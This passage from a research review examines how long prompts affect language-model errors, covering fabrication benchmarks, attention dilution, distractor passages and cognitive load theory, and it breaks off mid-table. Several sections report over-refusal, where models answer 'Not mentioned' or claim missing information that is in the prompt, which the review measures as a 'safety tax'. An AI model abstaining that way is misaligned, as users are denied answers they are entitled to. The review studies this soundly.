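The overload account predicts that errors become more common as prompts get longer. People often shorten this to "long prompts cause hallucination", which groups together three different errors. In the earlier example of a contract with a 60-day notice period, the model can miss the notice clause, or it can misread the contract and answer "14 days", a figure from the clause on late rent. If the user asks about a pet deposit that the contract doesn't mention, the model can also invent an amount. Longer prompts could make any one of these errors more common without affecting the others.

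### Asking about things that aren't in the documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on prompts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The experiment used 172 billion tokens in total.

In the test method, called RIKER, a program fills a database with made-up facts, then uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the program already has every fact, it can mark the models' answers without a human or a language model as judge. The models can't have learned the facts in training, because the facts are made up.

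Some questions can be answered from a single document, such as one about the monthly rent in a particular lease. Others require the model to combine documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The rest are probes, which can't be answered from the documents. A probe may ask about a person who isn't in the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The right reply to a probe is "Unknown" or "N/A", and the fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong.

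The rates below are each model's lowest across four temperature settings, so they are close to a best case.

| Prompt length | Models tested | Models below 10% | Lowest fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 35 | 7 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 128K | 26 | 5 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 200K | 11 | 0 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next) |

With prompts of 32K tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes, and the worst model, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, fabricated answers to 78 per cent.

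The table makes length look more harmful than it was, because the models in each row differ. At each length, Roig left out models that weren't designed for prompts that long, and the five with the lowest rates at 32K, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at 200K. Of the seven models below 10 per cent at 32K, only GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were tested at 200K, where Qwen3 Next was a quarter of a point above 10 per cent. Comparing each model's own rates at different lengths is more informative.

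### Gradual, abrupt and absent increases

These are the fabrication rates of the 11 models that ran at all three lengths.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed version | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% |
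| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |

The average error rate rose from 24 per cent at 32K tokens to 27 per cent at 128K and 39 per cent at 200K. More than half of the rise came from the two GLM models, and without them the average went from 26 to 30 to 35 per cent. The rate rose abruptly for the GLM models but fairly gradually for most of the others, such as Llama 4 Maverick. GLM 4.7 did better at 128K than at 32K, so a developer who tested it only up to 128K would have had no warning of its 47 per cent rate at 200K.

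Among the 26 models that ran at both 32K and 128K, the median change in fabrication rate was a rise of about 4 points. Seven models fabricated less at 128K, but four of those were weak models with an overall accuracy of at most 54 per cent even at 32K. Three good models barely changed: MiniMax M2 went from 6.6 to 7.2 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1 from 6.4 to 7.4, and Qwen3 Next from 7.0 to 8.0. Rises this small could be noise, since Qwen3 235B's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same hardware. DeepSeek's 32K figure is also uncertain because, on a different make of chip, the model fabricated answers to 14.4 per cent of the probes at that length. Roig attributes the higher rate to older software on those servers, but if that figure were right, DeepSeek's rate would have roughly halved at 128K.

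A model's accuracy can fall as prompts get longer even if its fabrication rate stays steady. Qwen3 4B fabricated about as often at 200K as at 32K, but its overall accuracy fell from 79 to 52 per cent because it got more of the questions that the documents did answer wrong. Some models find facts well but also invent them. At 32K, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90 per cent of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5 per cent of the probes and GLM to only 3.4 per cent.

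These results support the weaker version of the overload account, in which demand is one cause among several. But the choice of model mattered much more than length. Greater capacity, at least as measured by model size, didn't reliably prevent fabrication. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model fabricated more at 32K than the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 405-billion-parameter model still fabricated on 27 per cent of the probes. The study also has no short prompts for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fabrication at 32K results from length.

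### What temperature changed

Roig ran the models eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three should come out lowest in about three-quarters of the 90 combinations, which is 67 or 68. The actual count of 48 is lower than that, so it is no reason to raise the temperature. Temperature also had little effect on accuracy. The median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points at 32K, and most gaps at 200K were smaller than that. *HalluHard*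 also found small temperature effects.

Temperature had a clearer effect on endless repetition, in which a model generates text until it reaches the output limit. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14 per cent of questions at a temperature of zero and 2 per cent at a temperature of 1. GLM 4.7's rate at 200K fell from 2.6 to 0.05 per cent. Roig argues that greedy decoding can't escape a loop once the most likely next token continues it, whereas sampling at a higher temperature occasionally picks a different token. Endless repetition is not hallucination, but it was rare at 32K, so long prompts do seem to contribute to it.

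### Why an earlier study had different figures

The earlier *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER and reported larger changes with prompt length. The table shows two models' fabrication rates in both studies.

| Model and study | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6, earlier | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| GLM 4.6, later | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
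| Qwen3 Next, earlier | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 Next, later | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |

In the earlier study, Qwen3 Next appears far more reliable with a 128K prompt than with a 32K one, probably because the 32K test was too small. It had 110 questions, and only about a tenth of them were probes. Eight runs of 11 probes give 88 answers, and 36 wrong answers out of 88 is 40.9 per cent. A single probe that the model gets wrong every time adds 9 points to the rate, and repeating the same 11 probes does little to correct for an unlucky choice of questions. Roig likewise calls the figure "most likely a test measurement limitation".

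In the same paper's retest of ten models with four sets of 150 probes, Qwen3 Next's rate was 19.9 per cent. The text gives the prompt length as 128K, but a table gives it as 32K. Depending on which is correct, 19.9 per cent is either about twice or about half the model's rate at that length in the main test. For this model, the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the length of the prompt.

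The two studies also differ in temperature. The earlier one used only 0.4, while the later one reports each model's best result from four settings, which tends to lower the rates. Neither difference explains the collapse in GLM 4.6's performance, which appears in both studies and is far too large to be an effect of temperature. In the earlier study, its accuracy on single-document questions also fell from 94 per cent at 32K to 47 per cent at 200K. By that length it was missing or misreading facts as well as inventing them.

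Both studies used synthetic business documents in English, and nobody has yet confirmed the later results with a different test. Neither included closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Telling a model not to make things up

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested three closed models and one open model, and scored missing facts separately from fabrications. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which they had shortened to various lengths. Each prompt ended with 30 questions that asked for an inserted fact, required an inference from the inserted facts, or asked about something the text did not mention.

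The ordinary instructions told the model to infer the most logical answer if the text didn't state one. A stricter version also told it to reply "Not mentioned" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows results at each model's longest prompt, with the ordinary instructions first and the stricter ones second. The rate of invented answers is 100 minus the paper's "faithfulness" score.

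| Model and prompt length | Facts found | Correct inferences | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1M | 99% / 97% | 98% / 99% | 14% / 14% |
| GPT-5-mini, 272K | 89% / 72% | 88% / 68% | 27% / 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 175K | 68% / 67% | 48% / 48% | 22% / 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128K | 99% / 97% | 92% / 94% | 16% / 13% |

For GPT-5-mini, the stricter instructions prevented 17 invented answers per hundred questions about things not in the text, but also lost 17 correct answers per hundred questions about facts that were there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the lost answers to over-refusal, in which the model replies "Not mentioned" when the fact is in the text. They call this the "safety tax". The net effect depends on what users ask. If 90 of every 100 questions concern facts in the document, the instructions would lose about 15 correct answers and prevent about two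 invented ones.

The loss of facts was much smaller on average across all lengths, with GPT-5-mini losing 6 facts per hundred and avoiding 16 inventions. This is closer to the result in AbstentionBench, where a system prompt made models abstain more often but rarely when they didn't need to. The stricter wording made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude, so it isn't a dependable way to prevent inventions.

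With the ordinary instructions, invented answers were only slightly more common at full length than on average, by 0.5 points for Gemini, 1 for GPT-5-mini, 3 for DeepSeek and 5 for Claude. GPT-5-mini and Claude had larger losses in finding facts, of 7 and 11 points, so length mainly caused these two models to miss or misread facts. But even the shortest prompts were a tenth of each model's maximum, which is 100,000 tokens for Gemini. The baseline rates of invention may also be too high, because the ordinary instructions encouraged inference and never offered "Not mentioned" as a reply.

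In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through prompts of the maximum length. GPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the beginning and end, and none when they were bunched around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 100,000, but they treat the answers as independent, and all ten came from a single reply. In the failed run the model also got every inference wrong and invented nothing, as it would if it had answered "Not mentioned" to every question. A model that answers this way gets a perfect faithfulness score, so the score means little without the number of facts found.

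The grader was also GPT-5-mini, one of the models under test. A human who checked 60 of its grades disagreed with one.

### Changing only the amount of irrelevant text

In RIKER, longer prompts contain more leases and more names, so the task may also become harder as the prompt grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate length from difficulty by keeping the question and the relevant sentence the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma benefits if long prompts look unreliable, because it sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that developers don't have to put everything in the prompt. However, it has published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

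In one test, models had to answer "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" using a single sentence hidden among essays or scientific papers. All 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse as the text got longer. Performance fell faster when the hidden sentence had less in common with the question, even though the better models could match the same questions and sentences in short prompts.

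Chroma then added sentences that resembled the answer, such as advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm was greater in longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Longer prompts made the right sentence harder to find for both families, but whether a model then hallucinated depended on how readily it abstained.

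The same difference appeared in a more realistic test with 306 questions about past conversations. Chroma gave the models either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mostly because they abstained when given the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. A test that scored only correct answers would count these abstentions the same as wrong answers, so it would overstate how much more the Claude models hallucinate with long prompts.

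This is better evidence for the overload account than RIKER provides, because the demand increased while the facts needed for the answer stayed the same. Some of the results fit the account less well. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into a random order. Shuffling changed neither the length nor the topic, so the amount of text can't be the only thing that matters.

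### Newer models at up to a million tokens

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can search long prompts much better. A common test is MRCR v2, which uses a long conversation containing several similar requests. For example, the user might have asked for eight poems about rain, and the model has to reproduce the third. These scores are for versions with eight requests, except that the number of requests is uncertain for Sonnet 4.5 and for Gemini's shorter prompt.

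| Model | Shorter prompts | Around 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128K | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256K–512K | 96.3% at 512K–1M |

The Sonnet score is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, and the Gemini scores are from the trade magazine R&D World. The website allthings.how took the two Opus results from Anthropic's documentation, and the software developer Simon Willison reported Astra's on his blog. Google and Anthropic tested their own models, and Astra's scores come from OpenAI's own version of the test. R&D World warns that older scores are hard to compare because Google has moved to a harder variant. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

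Gemini 3 Pro lost about two-thirds of its score between 128K and a million tokens, whereas Astra's score barely changed. Newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4.7 did far worse than the model it replaced. All the models in the table accept prompts of a million tokens, so a context window of that size is little evidence of how well a model uses it.

High scores on MRCR also don't carry over to every task with a long prompt. In another test, models trace connections through a network that takes up more than 128,000 tokens. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80 per cent, Opus 4.6 at 61.5 and GPT-5.5 at 45.4. As Chroma points out, a longer prompt in this test also means a larger network, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the length.

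In both tests, the answer is in the prompt or can be worked out from it, so errors come from missing or confusing passages. Astra's score of 96.3 per cent is strong evidence that a model can now find the right passage among a million tokens. It is much weaker evidence about how often models make up answers, since Llama 3.1 70B found 90 per cent of the facts in RIKER's documents and still made up answers to half the questions about things the documents didn't mention.

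## Why long prompts cause errors

Chroma's experiments showed that models can do worse when only the text around the question grows, but they did not establish why. Extra text adds tokens that compete for attention, moves the relevant passage away from the start or end of the prompt, often includes passages that resemble the answer, and makes the prompt a length that was rare in training. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

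### Competition for attention

The softmax function, which turns scores into token probabilities, also produces the attention weights. Suppose one relevant token has a score that is higher by s than the scores of the n − 1 other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is then

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's score exceeds every other token's by s = 10, it gets about 96 per cent of the attention when the number of tokens, n, is 1,000, 18 per cent when n is 100,000 and 2 per cent when n is a million. This decline is called attention dilution. To keep half the attention, the token needs a margin of s = ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens, 11.5 at 100,000 and 13.8 at a million. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution must eventually happen in any ordinary language model, because the scores have fixed upper and lower limits.

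The proof doesn't establish at what length this becomes a problem, and real models can counter it in several ways. The required margin only doubles between 1,000 and a million tokens, so training can make attention sharp enough for the lengths people use. A model also has many attention heads in each of its many layers, and each head computes its own weights, so one may pick out the passage when another doesn't. Heads also differ in how their attention dilutes, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that they need different amounts of sharpening as the text gets longer.

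The worked example also assumes that all the other tokens are equally irrelevant. If ten of the 1,000 tokens had scores only 1 below the relevant token's, the relevant token's weight would fall from 96 to 21 per cent, almost as much as if 99,000 irrelevant tokens had been added to the prompt. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the sharpening a model needs depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) likewise bases its limit on the number of effective distractors, which need not grow with prompt length.

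In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model they trained to search documents. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to write the code of the document that answered a query. The attention figures below are for the layer where the model settles on the first digit.

| Documents in the prompt | Right document's share of the attention output | At least one head ranks it first | Model gives the right code |
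|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 (about a million tokens) | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

Gollapudi and colleagues then changed how the model computes attention. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 documents that a middle layer had ranked highest raised it to 18.8 per cent. These gains are good evidence that dilution was a cause of the errors.

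Most of the decline seems to come from the search getting harder rather than from competition for attention, since a larger collection contains more documents that almost answer the query. A conventional search system built from the same base model compares the query with each document separately, so its documents don't compete for attention, but its accuracy still fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent as the collection grew.

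### Where the passage is

Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models use information in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information at either end. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that this finding is commonly misread to mean that the middle of a prompt is safe to delete. A model may still need the information there even if it uses it poorly.

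The effect is now much weaker in some models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a prompt and filled the rest with other problems and their worked solutions. The results below are for prompts of about 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per cell and each developer's older model listed first.

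| Developer | Older model: end / middle | Newer model: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (MiMo-v2-Flash, MiMo-V2.5-Pro) | 96% / 8% | 100% / 68% |
| Zhipu (GLM-4.7-FlashX, GLM-5.1) | 90% / 56% | 96% / 98% |
| Moonshot (Kimi k2.5, Kimi-K2.6) | 98% / 92% | 94% / 96% |
| DeepSeek (V3.2, V4-Pro) | 98% / 98% | 100% / 96% |

Position alone rarely mattered. When the filler was unrelated news and Wikipedia text, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher in the middle of the prompt than at the end, compared with 88 points lower with other filler. Of the five older models, only Qwen 2.5 7B had a large and statistically clear loss with unrelated filler, about 30 points at 64,000 tokens.

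When the filler was problems without solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points worse if the problem they had to solve was in the middle of the prompt. But a prompt full of unanswered problems may not make clear which one to solve, and the prompt would then be partly at fault. Zhang and colleagues accept that what they call a position effect may be interference from the other questions.

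### Passages that resemble the answer

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the prompt length fixed and varied the share of misleading passages, which were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The rest was filler, either random Wikipedia text or a repeated sentence. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of the filler with misleading passages caused much of the total loss in accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions, it caused 58 per cent of the loss, compared with the 10 per cent expected if accuracy had fallen evenly as the share of misleading passages rose.

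The softmax explains this pattern. If a misleading passage draws r times as much attention as a filler passage, and p is the share of misleading passages, then in a long prompt the right passage keeps roughly this fraction of the attention it had at p = 0:

1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

With r = 50, the right passage keeps 17 per cent of its original attention when a tenth of the passages are misleading, and 2 per cent when all of them are. Making the first tenth misleading therefore reduces its attention by 83 percentage points, and making the other nine tenths misleading reduces it by only another 15.

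Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) report a weaker result in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer, and replaced 15 of the 19 strongest competitors with less relevant passages of the same length. Phi-2's share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5 to 30.5 per cent, but it had been 52.5 per cent with the right passage alone. The remaining gap may not be mainly due to length, because four strong competitors were still in the prompt, and on Gao and colleagues' account a few are enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

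Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether small models could recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a long prompt. Qwen2.5 1.5B was right at least 96 per cent of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11 to 21 per cent of the time when statements in the same format replaced the filler.

That fall in accuracy is weak evidence about attention, because many of the added statements gave a different code for the same river. Prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such statements on average, and nothing in the prompt marked the original as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter prompts without these contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or above. Liu also found that the attention left on the original sentence predicted errors far better than length did, explaining 35 to 58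 per cent of the variation. Among prompts without contradictions, where there were few errors to predict, it explained only 2 to 10 per cent. A more useful result is that the neutral filler did not reduce accuracy.

### Questions that share no words with the passage

A question is easier to match with a passage if the two have words in common. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

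*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small models. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7 to 17.2 per cent, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. On a more conventional question-answering task, both models started at around 85 per cent and lost only about 10 points.

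Dilution is a plausible explanation. A repeated word tends to produce a high attention score, while a link through background knowledge probably produces a lower one. In the formula for a single relevant token, reducing the margin from 10 to 8 cuts the token's weight at 32,000 tokens from 41 to 9 per cent. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and the low scores at 4,000 tokens suggest that the link was hard for these models even in fairly short prompts.

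### Length on its own

In all the explanations so far, the model fails to pick out the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models also fail after finding it. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with essays in between as filler. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 per cent.

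The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the filler, which stops the model from attending to it but keeps the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, the two open models they tested still lost 8 to 50 points, depending on the task. Accuracy also fell when the blank spaces came first and the information came right before the question. Larger closed models were less affected. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points with blank filler, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one set of mathematics problems.

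These losses aren't necessarily hallucinations. In one example, a prompt contained x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x₃. The model calculated that x₂ equals 100, but then responded that it didn't have the value of x₂ and declined to answer.

Liu repeated the masking experiment and added ordinary visible text for comparison. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5 1.5B recalled the secret code and answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU.

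| Filler | Secret code, 32,000 tokens | MMLU, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | not tested | 36.0% |

The model performed worse when the filler was hidden than when it was visible, and blank spaces reduced performance far more than text did. Both hidden filler and blank spaces are unlike a model's normal training input. Du and colleagues chose them as the least distracting fillers, but the unfamiliar input may have caused much of the drop in performance that the paper attributes to length. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens, so length alone could still impair reasoning in longer prompts. The evidence now suggests that length alone doesn't impair a model's ability to find a stated fact, at least up to 32,000 tokens in one small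 model.

Newer models have less trouble with length. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 per cent at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71 to 60 per cent. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it could still be real.

### Too few long examples in training

A model can learn to connect words that are 50,000 tokens apart only from texts at least that long, and most texts are much shorter. Mohsin and colleagues call this positional under-training and list it as one reason models use much less of their context window than its size suggests. Du and colleagues suspect the same cause, which would explain why masking does harm, since a masked prompt has a large gap in its positions.

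Some experiments support this indirectly. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested a correction for dilution on translation. The correction helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, presumably because training had already made attention sharp enough.

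Gollapudi and colleagues trained their search model on 256 documents at a time. It kept some accuracy on inputs up to about ten times that length, beyond which its accuracy collapsed. At 10,000 documents, another model with more long-context training scored 16 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for theirs. That model was also about seven times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length. A controlled test would train two identical models on the same amount of text and vary only the length of the documents.

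Training length explains the early losses less well, because much of the decline that Du and colleagues measured came within the first 7,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000.

### From a missed passage to an invented answer

None of these causes explains why a model that has missed a passage doesn't say that it can't find it. This may be partly because attention produces an output whether or not it has found anything relevant. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, the right document's share of that output fell by a factor of about 130, but the whole output shrank by only 36 per cent because a blend of the wrong documents had taken the right one's place. The strength of the signal therefore gave later layers little indication that the relevant part was missing.

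The model then has to turn this signal into a reply. Gollapudi and colleagues' model could only write a code, so every miss became a wrong answer. An assistant can reply "I can't find it", but only if that reply scores higher than every available answer, and a long document usually contains plausible ones. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 per cent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to one of the filler problems. For problems at the end, 22 per cent did, mostly because small whole numbers happened to coincide. Many of the wrong answers in the middle therefore came from the surrounding text and were not invented.

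Something similar could explain why many models fabricate more in longer prompts even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. If a user asks about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, the model must still attend to some of the text, and a larger file is more likely to contain another tenant's pet deposit. This is a guess, since Roig's study didn't trace where the invented answers came from. Whether a model gives such an answer also depends on how readily it abstains, as Chroma's comparison of Claude and GPT models showed.

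### What reordering, cutting and restating recover

If a simple change to the prompt restores accuracy, the model must have been able to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt and added a copy at the end. All nine models then scored within 4 points of their results with the problem only at the end. Adding a second copy in the middle helped less, and didn't help Qwen 2.5 7B at all, so repetition alone can't explain the recovery. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy in two of the four models that had lost it, while the other two remained 10 and 12 points short. The copy also makes the problem more prominent and shows the model which problem to solve, so the result doesn't prove that position was the cause.

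Shortening a prompt helps only if the right text is removed. Gao and colleagues report that filtering out misleading passages helps mainly because it shortens the prompt, and that removing them has a large additional benefit only when almost none are left. Automatic compression can reduce accuracy. In the NoLiMa results, LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens prompts by deleting words it rates as unimportant, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 29.8 per cent. On the conventional question-answering task, the score fell from 86.4 to 56.2 per cent, presumably because the tool deleted words that the answers depended on.

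Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. When there was no filler, accuracy was 70.6 per cent without recitation and 76.2 per cent with it, so the method reduced the loss from added text from about 35 points to under 10. This model could evidently find and copy what it needed, so most of the harm came from solving the problem with the long text still present.

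The same method helped GPT-4o much less on a harder task, in which the answer could depend on several documents. Recitation improved its scores by 2 to 4 points, but with or without recitation, accuracy fell by about 8 points as the prompt grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model has to search the full prompt before it can recite anything, so reciting can't recover a passage the model fails to find.

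## Tests of cognitive load theory on language models

Few of the experiments on long prompts were designed to test cognitive load theory, but since 2025 several papers have applied it directly to language models. These papers come closest to testing the overload account. Their value as tests depends on whether the researchers measured a limited capacity or only described a drop in accuracy as overload.

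### The theory and its critics

John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, introduced cognitive load theory in 1988 to improve teaching. It starts from working memory, the small store of things a person can think about at once. George Miller had estimated its capacity at about seven items in 1956. According to the theory, a person learns less from a task that needs too much of this capacity (de Jong, 2009, *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*).

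Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends on how many elements the learner has to consider together. A grammar rule that combines tense, gender and word order imposes much more of it than a single foreign word. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for example in a diagram whose labels are on another page. Many versions of the theory add germane load, the useful effort of learning. Prior knowledge can reduce the load, since someone who recognizes 1945 as a year has one item to remember instead of four digits. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, a 2019 restatement by Sweller and colleagues, states that the limits of working memory disappear for information already in long-term memory.

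If the loads add up, a person is overloaded when

intrinsic load + extraneous load > capacity

Suppose a student can handle seven elements at once and a poor layout adds three. The layout does no harm on a task with two elements, where the total is five, but it overloads the student on a task with five, where the total is eight. The same layout should therefore cause errors on hard tasks but not on easy ones. To test this, an experimenter has to vary both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the layout.

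Cognitive load theory is about learning. Sweller (2016), in *Working Memory, Long-term Memory, and Instructional Design*, assumes that people have not evolved to learn the subjects taught in schools and training courses, and so need explicit instruction. This does not imply that an overloaded person will make things up. A student who loses track of a problem may well leave the answer blank, so the overload account needs a further assumption to explain why overload would lead to hallucination.

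Psychologists measure load in people by asking them to rate their mental effort or by timing their responses to a second task. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (Zhang, 2025) also describes studies of brain activity in which theta waves strengthen at the front of the head and alpha waves weaken towards the back as load rises.

Without a separate measure like these, the theory can become circular. A student fails, a researcher concludes that the material was overloading, and the only evidence of overload is the failure. If another student succeeds with the same material, the researcher can say that student had capacity to spare. In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) repeats the charge that such after-the-fact explanations can make the theory unfalsifiable, and notes that psychologists lack reliable scales for distinguishing the types of load. De Jong's article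 discusses conceptual, methodological and practical problems with the theory. In *Seeking a science of instruction*, a reply in the same issue, Mayer (2009) called the critique thought-provoking and the theory one of the most influential in the field. A later critique, *Revisiting cognitive load theory*, raises doubts about the theory's usefulness in medical education and other complex subjects.

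### Five ways to present the same problem

The most careful test on models is CogLoadBench, which Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) introduced in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They kept each problem and its answer fixed and changed only how the prompt presented the problem. This avoids part of the circularity, because they decided which prompts had the higher load before any model answered them.

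The three kinds of problem are maths, context and analogy. In a typical maths problem, Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10, which leaves 241. A context problem describes a chain of five steps between invented substances, such as from Wesalu to Sexefe, and the model has to name the first substance. In an analogy problem, the model sees pairs such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho" and has to work out the rule (here, put an exclamation mark in front) and apply it to a new pair. The prompt usually mixes the target problem with others of the same kind, for a total of ten in maths and context and five in analogies, and repeats the target question at the end.

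Gupta and colleagues varied five features, one at a time:

- the number of other problems in the prompt, which act as distractors
- how closely the distractors resemble the target
- whether the model also has a second task, such as remembering the words TIGER, RED and JULY
- the order of the statements, which they shuffled within each problem or across all of them
- underspecification, where the model has to infer something that the prompt would otherwise state, as when "Rodipu" becomes "the latter"

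The study tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 200 problems per condition. The table shows average accuracy before and after each change.

| Change | Maths | Context | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 problems in the prompt | 89.3 → 86.8% | 93.3 → 90.8% | 75.5 → 38.3% |
| From 1 to 50 problems | 89.3 → 75.3% | 93.3 → 78.6% | not tested |
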